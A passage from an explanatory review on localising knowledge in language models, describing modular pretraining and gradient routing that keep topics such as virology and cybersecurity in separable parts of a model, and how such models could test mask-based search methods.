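Newer work has used larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. An 800-million-parameter model kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp separate from its main training data, and did nearly as well on that main data as a model trained on everything. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reached 32 billion parameters by routing gradients into small modules added to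 a frozen pretrained model. Because the pretrained model is frozen, the method controls only what the new training adds and does not move knowledge stored during pretraining.

Models in which the location of knowledge is known could also be used to check the search methods from earlier sections. A researcher could train a task-specific mask to remove biology from the looser model of Shilov and colleagues and see whether the mask selects the 256 neurons per layer reserved for biology. If the mask suppressed biology just as well through other neurons, it would have found places where access to the knowledge can be blocked, so a similar mask in an ordinary model would be weak evidence of where the knowledge is.
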